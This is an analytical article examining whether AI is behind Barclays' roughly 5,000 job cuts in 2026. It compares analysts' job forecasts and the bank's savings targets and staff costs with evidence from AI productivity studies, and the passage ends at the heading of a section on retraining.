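In late 2025, analysts at the American bank Morgan Stanley studied 35 European lenders with about 2.12 million staff. They estimated that the banks could cut 10% of those jobs, or about 212,000, by 2030, mostly in central services such as risk management and compliance. The Irish Times' *AI is forecast to ‘put 200,000 European banking jobs at risk’* (2026) attributes the threat to branch closures as well as AI, so AI accounts for only part of the estimated 10%.

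In May 2026, Morgan Stanley revised its forecast to a range of 10% to 20% over five years. The bottom of the range was the same as its earlier estimate, and the top was double. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its forecast* and other reports nonetheless presented the new forecast as a doubling, to about 400,000 jobs.

The analysts expected AI to raise productivity in bank operations by around 30%, according to Outlook Business. If that gain applied to the whole workforce, a bank could do the same work with about 23% fewer staff (1/1.3 is about 77%). A cut of 10% to 20% would then mean that banks had turned between roughly two-fifths and nearly nine-tenths of the gain into job cuts. The Next Web notes that no one has yet shown productivity gains turning into job cuts on a large scale across the sector.

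The digital bank Zopa commissioned the best-known British forecast from Juniper Research in 2025. City AM's *One in ten UK banking jobs at risk from AI* reports that 27,000 roles, a tenth of the UK banking workforce, are at risk by 2030. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Banks Will Invest £1.8 Billion into Artificial Intelligence (AI) by 2030* (2025) describes them as jobs that "may be lost or changed", which is a much weaker claim because the 27,000 could then include a compliance officer who keeps her job but starts using AI every day.

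Zopa says generative AI will save 187 million hours of work, 82% of them in back-office and compliance tasks. Spread evenly over five years, those hours equal the work of about 23,000 full-time employees. To reach its forecast of 27,000 affected jobs, Zopa therefore seems to have counted about one job for each full-time job's worth of hours saved, and to have made little allowance for banks using the time in other ways. Zopa also had an interest in a large number, because it published the research to launch a campaign to retrain banking workers in AI.

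In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey published in January 2025, 93 chief information and technology officers at banks expected their workforces to shrink by a net 3% on average within three to five years. The firm estimated that this would amount to up to 200,000 jobs worldwide. Nearly a quarter of the officers expected cuts of 5% to 10%. These executives know what their banks are building, but they may not set staffing levels.

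Bloomberg Intelligence's 2026 forecast for Europe was very different. It expected staff numbers at the top lenders to rise by an average of 4%, because banks would hire more engineers than they lost staff in middle-office jobs such as risk monitoring, according to City AM's *European banking jobs face AI reset*. Noetzel called this "realignment, not mass job losses, for now".

| Forecaster | Method | Expected change in jobs | Period |
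|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence, January 2025 | Survey of 93 bank technology chiefs | Net fall of 3% worldwide, up to 200,000 jobs | 3 to 5 years |
| Juniper Research for Zopa, 2025 | Research firm's estimate | 10% of UK banking jobs, about 27,000, lost or changed | By 2030 |
| Morgan Stanley, late 2025 | Analysts' estimate for 35 lenders | Fall of 10% in Europe, about 212,000 jobs | By 2030 |
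| Bloomberg Intelligence, 2026 | Analysts' estimate | Average rise of 4% at top European banks | None given |
| Morgan Stanley, May 2026 | Analysts' estimate, with a productivity gain of about 30% | Fall of 10% to 20% in Europe, up to about 400,000 jobs | 5 years |

Routine jobs in back and middle offices are most at risk in all the forecasts, and most of Barclays' second-half cuts are in support functions. But replacing old systems also reduces support jobs, so this overlap is weak evidence that AI is replacing staff.

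The cuts to developers are stronger evidence. Bloomberg Intelligence expected banks to make up for lost middle-office jobs by hiring engineers, but Barclays is cutting some of its software developers. The Business Times' *AI turns coders, lawyers and analysts into ghosts of London’s past* (2026) reports that advertised vacancies for software developers in the City of London had fallen from the hundreds to double digits by June. If other banks are also cutting developers, the period Noetzel meant by "for now" may already have ended. However, Barclays could still be hiring other kinds of engineer, and vacancies also fall when employers are short of money or worried about the economy.

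Morgan Stanley's forecast also describes a gentler process than the one at Barclays. Its analysts noted that 27% of European banks' staff are over 50 and thought that many could leave "through natural attrition alone", so banks could shrink by not replacing people who retire or resign. If so, AI's effect will be that banks advertise fewer jobs, and announcements like Barclays' will be a poor guide to it.

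### The analysts' doubts

Russ Mould, an investment analyst at the British broker AJ Bell, thought it was too early for AI to be reshaping banks. *Human Resources Director*, citing the BBC, reports that he believed banks had not yet made big moves towards using AI widely. He expected them to consider security and customer service before adopting it to save money. His caution is reasonable, since a bank that wrongly refuses a payment or leaks customer data could lose far more than it saves on salaries.

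Mould's view has some support from within Barclays, since Venkatakrishnan and the new AI chief both described widespread use of AI as still to come. But his point doesn't rule out cuts in one department. Barclays could give its developers AI tools and cut some of their jobs long before it lets AI handle customers' money.

Other analysts had similar doubts before the announcement. Around the start of 2026, Jason Napier, the head of European banks research at UBS, said that banks "aren't delivering improved efficiency yet" because they had not yet put the new tools fully to use. He also expected AI to change financial services significantly, and his remark was about ten months old when Barclays announced the cuts, a long time in AI. Pim Hilbers of the consultancy BCG told Fortune (2025) that headcount in banking had been "stable to slightly declining" for a decade and that he didn't expect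 this to change soon. More recently, Mawson reported that the consultancy McKinsey thought AI job losses worldwide had been lower than expected.

The comment by Will Howlett of Quilter Cheviot about technology spending and headcounts supports the idea that technology is replacing bank staff. But much of that spending must have gone on ordinary computer systems rather than AI, so the comment fits Venkatakrishnan's account at least as well as Norman's.

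The speed of the cuts doesn't show whether AI is behind them either. Morgan Stanley's range works out at 2% to 4% of jobs a year, and Barclays is cutting about 5% in one year. AI could be replacing staff faster than the analysts expected, or much of the programme could equally have other causes. British banks had already shed staff at a similar rate before the 2026 cuts. City AM cites figures, published by the magazine The Banker in 2025, that show employee numbers at British lenders falling by 5.25%, the steepest drop since 2018.

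### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be a list of the teams that lost jobs, showing whether Barclays had replaced their systems. If the cuts are concentrated around platforms the bank has retired, Howlett's explanation is enough. AI would be the more likely cause if teams of developers or document checkers shrank but still did as much work on the same systems.

The amount of work matters because a bank can also cut jobs to save money. If it does, the work should pile up or reappear elsewhere, for instance as higher spending on contractors, and the bank might refill the same jobs in a better year. KBRA's *Banks May Cut More Jobs in AI-Driven Workforce Realignment* argues that jobs made redundant by technology at American banks are unlikely to come back even if the labour market strengthens. Rehiring would therefore count against both Howlett and Norman. If the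 bank did not rehire, that would point to technology, but it would not show whether the technology was AI.

Over time, it should become easier to distinguish job cuts due to AI from those due to the older systems work. Merging platforms stops producing new savings once the work is done, but AI tools are still improving, so savings from them could continue for years. If Barclays keeps cutting support jobs at a similar pace well after the overhaul is complete, without losing output or moving the work elsewhere, it will be hard to explain the cuts without AI.

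## Would the savings plan have required the cuts without AI?

Barclays had promised investors large savings before it announced how many jobs it would cut. The bank's accounts and its earlier cuts suggest that a savings plan of that size would have led to most of the roughly 5,000 job cuts even without AI. If so, AI mattered less than many headlines implied.

### The third-quarter results

Barclays made £2.32 billion before tax in the three months to September 2026, up 12% on a year earlier. Analysts had expected £2.44 billion, according to 杨. Income rose 3% to £7.4 billion, against a forecast of £7.6 billion.

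Most of the shortfall in income came from the Investment Bank, which brought in £3.13 billion instead of the expected £3.32 billion. Its income from trading shares rose 47% to £1.01 billion, which Norman attributes to volatile markets during the US-Iran war. Income from trading bonds, currencies and commodities fell 19%, also to about £1.01 billion, compared with the £1.28 billion analysts had forecast.

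The 12% rise in profit overstates the improvement. Barclays' *2025 Results Announcement* (2026) records a £235 million charge in the third quarter of 2025 for compensating car loan customers. Without it, that quarter's profit would have been about £2.31 billion, almost the same as a year later. onvista's *Barclays steigert Gewinn weniger als gedacht* (2026) adds that the bank set aside less for bad loans in the 2026 quarter, which also raised profit. However, that quarter included £201 million of structural cost actions, without which profit would have grown faster.

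Barclays plans another £300 million of these actions in the fourth quarter, according to Libre Mercado's *Barclays gana un 17% más hasta septiembre* (2026). That would bring the total for the year to about £600 million, twice the usual amount, of which about £100 million came in the first half. The bank expects total costs of about £18.5 billion in 2026 and £18.4 billion in 2027, both higher than the £17.7 billion it spent in 2025, before the cuts.

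Barclays also announced a £500 million share buyback and confirmed its targets for 2026 and 2028 (*Barclays Q3 Results Rise, To Buy Back £500 Mln Shares*, 2026).

The disappointing quarter can't explain the job cuts, because the bank had started them months earlier. But its managers were already under pressure over costs. Two days before the results, Norman (2026) wrote in *Barclays set for investment bank boost as overhaul in focus* that Venkatakrishnan would have to show progress in his overhaul of the bank.

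### How the savings target grew

The overhaul began with a three-year plan in February 2024, which included £2 billion of gross efficiency savings by the end of 2026. Barclays saved about £1 billion in 2024 and £700 million in 2025. The research firm Edison Group noted that the bank was one quarter early in reaching its 2025 savings target of about £500 million.

In February 2026, with £300 million of the first target still to be saved, Barclays set a second target of about £2 billion for 2026 to 2028. The outstanding £300 million counts towards both targets, so the total for the five years from 2024 is about £3.7 billion rather than £4 billion. On that month's results call, Cross told analysts that the new savings would be "split roughly evenly across the years", or about £670 million a year (Barclays' *BCS Q4 2025 Earnings Call*).

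RTÉ's *Barclays lifts profit, raises targets as looks to AI to trim costs* noted that Barclays was counting on AI to help, but the planned savings of £670 million a year are smaller than the average of £850 million a year the bank saved in 2024 and 2025. Venkatakrishnan attributed those earlier savings largely to simpler processes and the sale of businesses that no longer fitted the bank's strategy. He described AI mainly as something for the next three years.

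AI may have helped Barclays meet an ordinary savings target, because savings get harder to find over time. A bank closes its most obviously wasteful operations first, and may then need better technology to keep saving even at a slower pace. But this doesn't suggest that AI led Barclays to set an unusually ambitious target.

The plan also did not specify how many jobs to cut. On the February call, Alvaro Serrano, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked how far Barclays would reduce its support staff by 2028. Venkatakrishnan said the bank did not have "an explicit target in terms of number of employees". Cross said that most of the savings would come from technology, through cheaper software projects and more modern platforms. Venkatakrishnan had already given an example from Cross's department, which was reducing the number of detailed accounting ledgers for part of the trading business from 11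 to three, a change that saves staff time without needing AI.

In July, Cross increased the year's structural cost actions by up to £300 million and predicted a return of around 100% within 12 months. In October, she told analysts to expect more than £1.1 billion of gross savings in 2027.

The July spending accounts for most of the increase from £670 million to about £1.1 billion. An extra £300 million of spending with a 100% return should save about £300 million in 2027, which brings the total to £970 million and leaves about £130 million to explain.

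Some of that may be savings Barclays has brought forward. Norman gives the three-year target in October as "over £2bn", compared with "about" £2 billion in February. If the total is still close to £2 billion, more than half of it now falls in 2027, leaving around £900 million for 2026 and 2028 combined, compared with about £1.3 billion under the original even split.

Barclays therefore seems to have sped up its plan more than enlarged it. Better AI tools might have given the bank more projects worth spending on, but in July Cross attributed the extra spending to strong profits.

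### How a saving moves the cost-to-income ratio

In 2025, Barclays spent £17.7 billion to earn £29.1 billion, a cost-to-income ratio of 61%. It aims to lower that ratio to the high 50s in 2026 and the low 50s in 2028.

On its 2025 figures, Barclays could have lowered its cost-to-income ratio by one percentage point either by cutting about £290 million of costs or by increasing income by about £490 million with no change in costs.

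Barclays' plan relies on holding costs fairly steady while income grows. Libre Mercado reports that the bank expects income of about £31.5 billion in 2026. If that grew by 5%, income in 2027 would be about £33 billion, and costs of £18.4 billion would give a cost-to-income ratio of 56%. Without the £1.1 billion of savings, costs would be £19.5 billion and the ratio would be 59%, about three percentage points higher.

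Barclays needs such large savings just to keep its costs flat. By the same calculation, costs would otherwise rise by £1 billion in a single year, from £18.5 billion to £19.5 billion. This is partly because of inflation and partly because Barclays plans to double its annual investment in its existing businesses by 2027, spending much of the money on technology. It is also taking on the running costs of the lender Best Egg, which Cross put at about £300 million this year and £400 million in 2028.

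Spending on AI could contribute to the job cuts even if AI did none of the work of the people leaving. Venkatakrishnan said in February that the extra investment included "embedding AI at scale across the group". If Barclays weren't paying for AI, it might have planned to invest less and sought smaller savings. But Barclays does not say how much of the investment is for AI, and its other technology projects would have needed funding anyway.

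The third-quarter ratio is also a sign of pressure on costs. Venkatakrishnan pointed out that it had improved from 63% to 62% in a year. But it would have been about 59% in both years without the car-loan charge in 2025 and the £201 million of structural cost actions in 2026. The 2025 quarter probably included some structural cost actions too, so the bank's everyday operations seem to have become no more efficient over the year. This comparison relies on a single quarter with weak bond trading, and the ratio was much better in the first half. Still, a finance director who relies on this measure would have had reason to look for savings with or without AI.

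### How much 5,000 jobs would save

If the 5,000 job cuts produced the whole £1.1 billion, each would have to save £220,000 a year, far more than Barclays spends on a typical employee.

Barclays reported total compensation costs of £9.25 billion in its 2025 results. That is roughly £99,500 for each of its about 93,000 staff, including bonuses, pensions and the employer's payroll taxes. Bonuses for highly paid traders and deal-makers push up this average. Without bonuses and other performance pay, it is about £77,000, which is probably closer to the cost of someone in operations or finance.

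Barclays spent another £834 million on staff who were building software. It treats the software as an asset and spreads this cost over several years instead of counting it all immediately. Including the £834 million raises the average to about £108,000.

| What the average includes | Cost per employee | Saving from 5,000 jobs | Share of £1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries only | £55,000 | £274 million | 25% |
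| All compensation except performance pay | £77,000 | £386 million | 35% |
| All compensation | £99,500 | £497 million | 45% |
| All compensation, plus pay for building software | £108,000 | £542 million | 49% |

On these figures, the job cuts account for between a quarter and a half of the savings, and about a third is the most reasonable estimate. The calculation assumes that the 5,000 and 93,000 figures are based on the same way of counting staff, that the people leaving cost about as much as the average in each row, and that Barclays doesn't replace them. It also assumes that the bank saves nothing on these jobs in 2026 and a full year's pay for each in 2027.

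The last assumption is too generous. Barclays' running total adds together the new savings from each year, so the 2027 figure should include only savings that are new that year. Someone who left at the end of March 2026 saves the bank nine months' pay in 2026 and adds only three months' pay in 2027. If the first 1,000 departures were spread evenly over the first half of 2026 and the other 4,000 over the second, the new saving in 2027 would equal a full year's pay for about 3,250 people. At £77,000 each, that is £250 million, or 23% of the total. If most of the second group left close to the end of the year, the share would be nearer 30%.

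Two other details point to a lower figure. A significant share of the cuts will fall in India, where back-office pay is much lower than in Britain. Cutting developers may also do little to reduce reported costs in 2027, because if Barclays was spreading their pay over several years in its accounts, the saving will be spread in the same way. The cuts that Cross linked most clearly to AI may therefore contribute the least to the £1.1 billion at first.

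Cross's promise of a 100% return is a check on these estimates. Barclays expects to spend about £500 million on structural cost actions in the second half of 2026, which at that return should save about £500 million in 2027, or 45% of the total. That figure includes any savings from closing offices or shutting down old systems, so the job cuts alone are unlikely to account for much more.

The other £600 million or so has to come from elsewhere. Part of it will come from Tesco Bank, the supermarket's banking business, which Barclays took over in 2024 and has been running partly on separate systems. Barclays expects to save about £200 million by 2028 as it combines that business with its own. It spent £929 million on outsourcing in 2025, up 34% in a year, so it could also save a good deal by outsourcing less.

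This supports Venkatakrishnan's remark about the icing and the cake, at least as a description of the savings. Even if AI were the only reason for all 5,000 job cuts, they would provide less than half of the savings Barclays expects in 2027. AI could produce other savings, such as by making software projects cheaper, but the size of the savings plan is not evidence that AI has replaced 5,000 people.

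### How many cuts a plan of this size would need

The savings also give a rough forecast of job cuts that ignores AI. The £1.1 billion is about 6% of the £18.5 billion that Barclays expects to spend in 2026. If Barclays reduced every kind of cost, including staff, by the same proportion, it would cut about 5,500 of its 93,000 jobs.

Barclays is actually cutting about 5,000 jobs. The forecast is only a rough guide, because a bank can save on buildings and suppliers first. It also uses a single year's savings as the target for cuts that Barclays is making over 2026. But it is close enough to the actual figure that the size of the cuts needs no explanation beyond the savings target. A bank with the same target and no AI might well have announced similar cuts.

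The types of jobs being cut are also less unusual than they appear. Reuters treated the 60% share of cuts in support functions as a sign that AI was reducing the need for such staff, but Venkatakrishnan said in February that three quarters of Barclays' employees were "engaged in operating the bank". He included technology, operations, compliance, risk, finance, human resources and legal staff in this group of about 70,000 people.

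If the October figure uses the same definition, support functions are losing a smaller share of their jobs than the rest of the bank. The second-half cuts would remove about 2,400 support jobs, or 3.4% of the 70,000 support staff. The other 1,600 would come from the roughly 23,000 people who deal with customers or earn income directly, or 7% of that group. EconoTimes cautions that Cross's 60% referred to the bank's "related actions", not the job cuts, and Barclays may have defined support functions differently in October. Even so, a 60% share can't show that the bank is singling out support staff, because they make up most of its workforce.

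Barclays was looking for savings well before it set the current target. City AM's *Barclays shares rise after new buyback launch and jump in income* reports that the bank called in the consultancy McKinsey in 2025 to look for duplicated work in the Investment Bank and for tasks it could automate. Neither kind of saving has to involve AI.

This doesn't show that Barclays had to make the cuts. Keeping all 5,000 staff would cost about £390 million a year using the average without performance pay, or about £500 million using the average with it. That would raise the 2027 ratio in the earlier example from 56% to about 57%. If income grew by another 5% in 2028 and costs stayed at £18.4 billion, the ratio that year would be about 53%, or just over 54% with the 5,000 still employed. Barclays would probably have narrowly missed its target unless it saved the money elsewhere.

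The £500 million buyback would also have covered roughly a year's pay for the same people. But a buyback isn't an operating cost, so cancelling it would not have improved the ratio. Barclays chose both the target and the payments to shareholders. Given those choices, it needed savings of about this size, and cutting jobs was an obvious way to make some of them.

### The cuts of 2023

Barclays had already made cuts on this scale with little help from AI. In 2023, it cut about 5,000 posts from a workforce that press reports put at 84,000. That was about 6% of staff, slightly more than the share it is cutting in 2026. As in 2026, most of the posts were in support functions, and the bank cited efficiency and automation.

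Barclays' financial position was worse at the time. Cyprus Mail reported in October 2023 that competition for savers was reducing what the bank earned on its lending and deposits, and that the Investment Bank had had another poor quarter. Barclays' shares fell by as much as 8% in one morning, even though its profit had just beaten forecasts.

The main technology behind current talk of AI job losses was still new in 2023. By the end of that year, ChatGPT had been public for little more than a year, and large banks were only beginning to try similar tools. The similarity between the two rounds is therefore good evidence that Barclays can cut 5,000 jobs in a year without AI. It is weaker evidence that the bank could do so without any help from technology, because Barclays also gave automation as a reason for the 2023 cuts.

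Barclays' workforce grew again after the earlier cuts, reaching about 93,000 people by the end of 2025. If the 84,000 figure dates from before the cuts, and both figures count staff in the same way, the cuts left 79,000 people and the bank then added about 14,000.

Some of the growth came from acquisitions. Barclays took on employees from Tesco Bank and from Kensington, a mortgage lender it bought in 2023. It also hired investment bankers in 2023 and 2024 to win more business advising companies.

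Another possible reason is that Barclays moved contractors onto its own payroll, which raises the number of employees without adding workers. The 2025 accounts show little sign of this. Spending on temporary staff rose 15% that year, to £70 million, and spending on outsourcing rose much more. Both would normally fall if a bank were bringing the work in-house. But those accounts compare 2025 only with 2024, so Barclays could have moved the contractors earlier.

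The growth in headcount makes it hard to tell from the 2023 cuts whether automation permanently replaced anyone. If Barclays later hired people to do the same work, the cuts saved money only temporarily. If it mostly added bankers and the staff of companies it bought, the jobs it cut may never have been refilled. The headcount totals are consistent with either explanation, and the same problem will arise with the 2026 cuts if Barclays keeps buying businesses.

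The precedent also can't prove that Barclays would have cut these particular jobs in 2026 without AI. Barclays may have made the easiest cuts in 2023 and so needed AI for another round. That could be true of some teams, especially the developers, but it is less convincing for the bank as a whole, because Barclays started 2026 with about 9,000 more staff than the 84,000 it reported in 2023, including those of a bank it was still merging with its own.

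## Is AI doing the work that is being cut?

A savings target explains why Barclays wanted fewer staff, but not how it will manage without them. If AI has taken over their work, the shrinking teams should already be using AI tools, and those tools should save about as many hours as the bank is losing. That is about 8.5 million hours a year, assuming 5,000 full-time employees who each work 1,700.

Venkatakrishnan said on the February 2026 results call that Barclays was using more than 250 AI tools and models. He described only a few, some of which were new or unfinished. The table lists those few, along with GitLab, a software platform that he did not describe as AI, and a trial with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks.

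| Tool | Who uses it | Stage in 2026 | Effect reported by Barclays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | About 90% of staff | In use | More than 1 million hours saved in 2025 |
| GitLab | 19,000 developers | In use | Code implemented 15% faster |
| Chatbot for currency trading | Investment Bank traders and clients | Recently launched in February | Price quotes 75% faster |
| Chatbot in the US banking app | US Consumer Bank customers | Launching in February | Responses to queries 95% faster |
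| AI for credit risk reports | Staff who assess corporate loans | In development in February | None given |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Not specified | Trial from April | None given |

The two largest speed improvements are in parts of the bank that are not the focus of the cuts. Both are also reductions in how long a customer or trader waits, which can be very different from how much work an employee saves. If a computer already produced the old quote, producing it faster may save no labour.

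### Software developers

The 19,000 developers are equivalent to about a fifth of Barclays' workforce, although the figure may include contractors. They write new software, repair old programs, test changes, fix security flaws and work out with other departments what a system needs to do. AI has been most useful for writing and testing code, so a developer who spends most of the week on other work gains less from it.

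Venkatakrishnan said that giving developers GitLab, a platform for storing, testing and releasing code, meant "we are now able to implement code 15% faster". GitLab sells AI features, but he didn't mention them, and putting everyone on one platform can speed up releases without AI. The 15% therefore doesn't measure AI's effect. It may not even measure developers' output, since "implement" could refer to how quickly finished code goes live.

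In October, Cross gave AI as a reason for needing fewer developers, but in her reported remarks she did not name a coding tool or say how much more productive AI had made them.

Research at other companies makes her claim believable. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to an AI assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

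A smaller trial in early 2025 found the opposite. The research group METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on, and those tasks took 19% longer. This result is out of date, though people still cite it as evidence that AI doesn't help good programmers.

In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect, but METR thought the follow-up understated the benefit because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Coding tools have since improved, and can now carry out whole tasks that earlier assistants could only help with.

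None of these trials took place in a bank's systems, where developers often work on old code and need approval to change anything that handles payments. Still, a gain of 15% to 25% in the coding part of the job would be unsurprising at Barclays in 2026.

### Operations and back-office staff

Operations staff process payments, match records from different systems, check customers' documents and handle cases that a computer rejects. Other support staff prepare accounts, risk reports, contracts and personnel records.

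The main AI tool Barclays has described for this kind of work is Microsoft Copilot, which drafts documents, summarises meetings and searches a company's files. Barclays announced in June 2025 that it would extend Copilot from an initial 15,000 staff to the rest of the bank. By February, about 90% of employees were "on the system", which may mean only that they had access.

The million hours that Copilot saved in 2025 equal about 600 full-time jobs. That is 0.6% of the workforce, or 12% of the 5,000 jobs Barclays is cutting. The time saved averages about 12 hours for each of some 84,000 employees, or three minutes per working day.

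Many employees had Copilot for only part of 2025, so it should save more hours in 2026. But even twice the hours saved in 2025 would equal the working hours of only about 1,200 people. Copilot would have had to save more than eight times as many hours as in 2025 to match the working hours of 5,000 people.

Venkatakrishnan did not explain how the bank counted the hours. Such figures often come from asking employees how much time they think they save, and the answers vary widely. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users in the Government Digital Service's three-month trial with 20,000 British civil servants said they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Barclays' figure is much lower, perhaps because many of its staff got the tool late or rarely used it.

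Time saved on individual tasks may not lead to more output. The Department for Business and Trade ran a trial of 1,000 Copilot licences in late 2024. Users saved time on writing and summarising, but its evaluators found no robust evidence that the department had become more productive. They had collected little data on productivity, and the trial used an early version of Copilot, so the result is a reason for caution rather than evidence that the tool has no effect.

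Some of the bank's more ambitious projects could replace more back-office work. Venkatakrishnan said in February that the systems for assessing loans to companies "remain overly manual". Barclays was rebuilding them and using AI to gather data, analyse it and write reports. That could save hours on each loan review, but he said the work was still under way, so it is unlikely to explain the 1,000 jobs lost in the first half of the year.

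### UK retail banking roles

The cuts focus on the retail bank, according to the BBC report cited by Human Resources Director. This business employs branch staff, call centre agents and people who process mortgages, cards and complaints, but there is less public evidence of AI here than in Barclays' other businesses.

The chatbot that Venkatakrishnan described is for American customers. His main example of better service in Britain was a platform that speeds up applications from more than 26,000 mortgage brokers, and he did not describe it as AI. Ingham reports that Maru, the head of the retail bank, said in April that AI was streamlining internal processes, but without giving a figure or naming a tool.

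Barclays is also one of eight firms in the second group of the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, in which companies test AI applications with the regulator and its technical partner, Advai. The tests began in April and should finish by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the job cuts. An application that is still in testing is unlikely to have done much of the work of people who left in the summer. Barclays could be cutting jobs because it expects the test to succeed, but that would be risky.

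Cross reported in October that call centre volumes had fallen 10%, the clearest measurement from the retail side. If each agent handles as many calls as before, the bank needs 10% fewer agents. The fall may have little to do with AI, since customers who can replace a lost card in the banking app don't need to call.

AI could further reduce the number of agents by helping them answer the remaining calls. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used data on 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during online chats, and agents who had it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents got only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

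Suppose a call centre with 100 agents had both improvements. A 10% fall in calls would cut the number of agents needed to 90, and a 15% gain in productivity would cut it further to about 78. AI would account for 12 of the 22 jobs no longer needed. The split at Barclays could be quite different, because Cross gave no figure for the gain in productivity.

The assistant in that study used an early language model, and newer systems can handle some conversations without a human agent, so the 15% figure is a poor guide to what a bank could achieve now by letting AI speak to customers directly. But such a system can explain these cuts only if Barclays is using one in Britain.

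### From faster work to fewer jobs

If the amount of work is fixed, a team whose members each produce 20% more needs about 83% as many people (1/1.2), so it can lose about 17% of its staff. The reduction is smaller than the productivity gain because only the people who remain produce the extra 20%.

For Barclays' 19,000 developers, that would be almost 3,200 jobs. A 15% gain in output would free about 2,500, slightly more than all the support jobs the bank is cutting in the second half of 2026. In theory, an ordinary improvement in coding could therefore account for all of those cuts.

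But the calculation assumes that developers do all their work 15% faster. If only coding speeds up, and it takes up a third of their time, the bank saves about 4% of their hours, equivalent to roughly 830 developers.

The amount of work is also likely to grow, because large companies usually have a backlog of software projects they can't afford, and cheaper development makes more of them worthwhile. If the work grows by 10% while output per developer rises by 20%, the bank needs only about 8% fewer developers. If both grow by 20%, it needs the same number as before.

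Barclays has plenty of new work for its developers, since much of its extra investment is going into technology. A bank with more projects would normally want more developers unless they had become more productive, so the decision to cut them fits Cross's explanation. But Barclays could also be buying software from suppliers or handing projects to outside firms, leaving less of the work to its own developers.

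Productivity gains lead to job cuts only if managers choose to make them. Venkatakrishnan told analysts in February that the bank hoped to use higher productivity to improve "the quality and delivery of services", which suggests that Barclays expected some of the time saved to go into better service instead of job cuts.

On the same call, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked him whether putting AI to work was taking companies longer than expected. He broadly agreed. "You can't leave pieces of this undone," he said, explaining that the bank had to redesign each process from beginning to end as well as give everyone a tool.

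If AI drafts a loan review in minutes but an employee must still copy the figures from three systems and wait for two managers to sign it, the review may take almost as long as before. The bank can cut jobs only when it also changes the other steps, and AI is then only one of the reasons it needs fewer people.

There is some evidence that AI's effects on jobs take time to appear. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development and customer support, and linked their answers to official employment records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average, but the researchers found no significant effect on hours or pay. The surveys ended in 2024, before companies had the much better tools of 2026, so the study is stronger evidence that the effects are delayed than that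 they will never appear.

### How the same jobs could go without AI

Barclays is moving its applications to the cloud as part of the overhaul of its systems. By February, 89% of them ran there, up from 75% two years earlier. Companies that run their software in the cloud generally need fewer people to set up and maintain machines.

In the retail bank, the most obvious explanation for the cuts other than AI is the combination with Tesco Bank. Tesco Bank, whose systems Barclays ran alongside its own, added about £400 million to the retail bank's costs in 2025, including £100 million spent on combining the two businesses, according to the call transcript published by Equibles. Once the businesses are combined, Barclays no longer needs two sets of people to run card systems, handle complaints and check for fraud.

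Barclays expects to save £200 million on Tesco Bank by 2028. If half of that came from cutting staff who cost £77,000 each, about 1,300 jobs would go. Retail staff probably cost less than that, so the number could be higher. Only some of those jobs would go in 2026, but the merger gives Barclays a good reason to cut retail jobs whether or not it uses AI.

The bank can also reduce the number of managers. A department with 1,000 staff needs 200 first-line managers if each supervises five people, but only 125 if each supervises eight, so it can cut 75 jobs without buying any technology. Barclays gave the removal of management layers as a reason for cuts in 2023, and the "organisational simplification" in its 2026 results may well include further cuts of this kind.

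AI could have helped with any of these changes. Developers can use it to translate old code, which makes a system cheaper to retire, and managers may find it easier to supervise larger teams if software prepares their reports. But Barclays was replacing systems and removing managers before it had such tools, so it would probably have made many of these changes anyway.

### What the cuts in India suggest

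The back-office jobs that Barclays is cutting in India are the kind that banks generally moved abroad for the lower wages. If an Indian employee costs a third as much as a British one, the bank has to cut three jobs in India to save as much as it would by cutting one in Britain.

The cuts to jobs in India make it less likely that Barclays is simply moving work to cheaper staff, as it could have done in an earlier round of cuts. Few places would be much cheaper than India, so the bank probably expects some of the work to disappear. Much of the back-office work there is also routine processing of documents and data, which AI does well.

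But the same work disappears when a bank replaces old systems, so the cuts in India are moderately good evidence that technology is a cause but weak evidence that AI in particular is.

The cuts in India could also reflect where the staff are. If a large part of the support workforce is in India, even cutting the same share of jobs in every location would fall heavily there. Barclays might also find it easier to cut jobs in India than to negotiate with Unite and face criticism from British politicians. The number of Indian employees in each support function would help distinguish between these explanations, especially if it showed that India was losing a larger share of its staff than Britain.

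### Why 60% is not AI's share

The figure of 60% for support functions describes where the jobs are in the organisation, although it has encouraged people to think that AI is behind most of the cuts. In February, Venkatakrishnan explained that "support functions" was partly a legal term at Barclays, for the staff of Barclays Execution Services, a company within the group.

A human resources manager who loses her job because Barclays merges two teams counts toward the 60%, even if neither team used AI. A branch employee whose work moves to an AI system probably counts toward the other 40%. AI's true share of the cuts could therefore be well below 60% or, in principle, above it.

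The executives' statements show only that AI accounts for some but not all of the cuts. A more precise estimate requires assumptions about the jobs.

If all 19,000 developers are support staff, they make up about 27% of that group of roughly 70,000. If they lose jobs at the same rate as their colleagues, they account for about 650 of the 2,400 support cuts in the second half of the year. The News International reports that support functions and development teams are the hardest hit, so the true number may be higher. At twice the average rate, it would be about 1,300. AI is unlikely to be the only reason for all of those cuts, because Barclays has also worked to simplify its systems.

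Copilot might account for 300 to 600 of the job cuts, assuming it saves twice as many hours in 2026 as in 2025 and Barclays cuts jobs equivalent to between a quarter and half of that time. Some of these would be developer jobs, which the first estimate already includes.

On these figures, AI could account for roughly 1,000 of the 5,000 cuts, or about a fifth. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because it leaves out tools that Barclays has not described and relies on a guess about how many developers are leaving. AI could account for most of the cuts only if Barclays had made far larger savings from it than any it has reported.

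## Could the staff be retrained or moved instead of dismissed?

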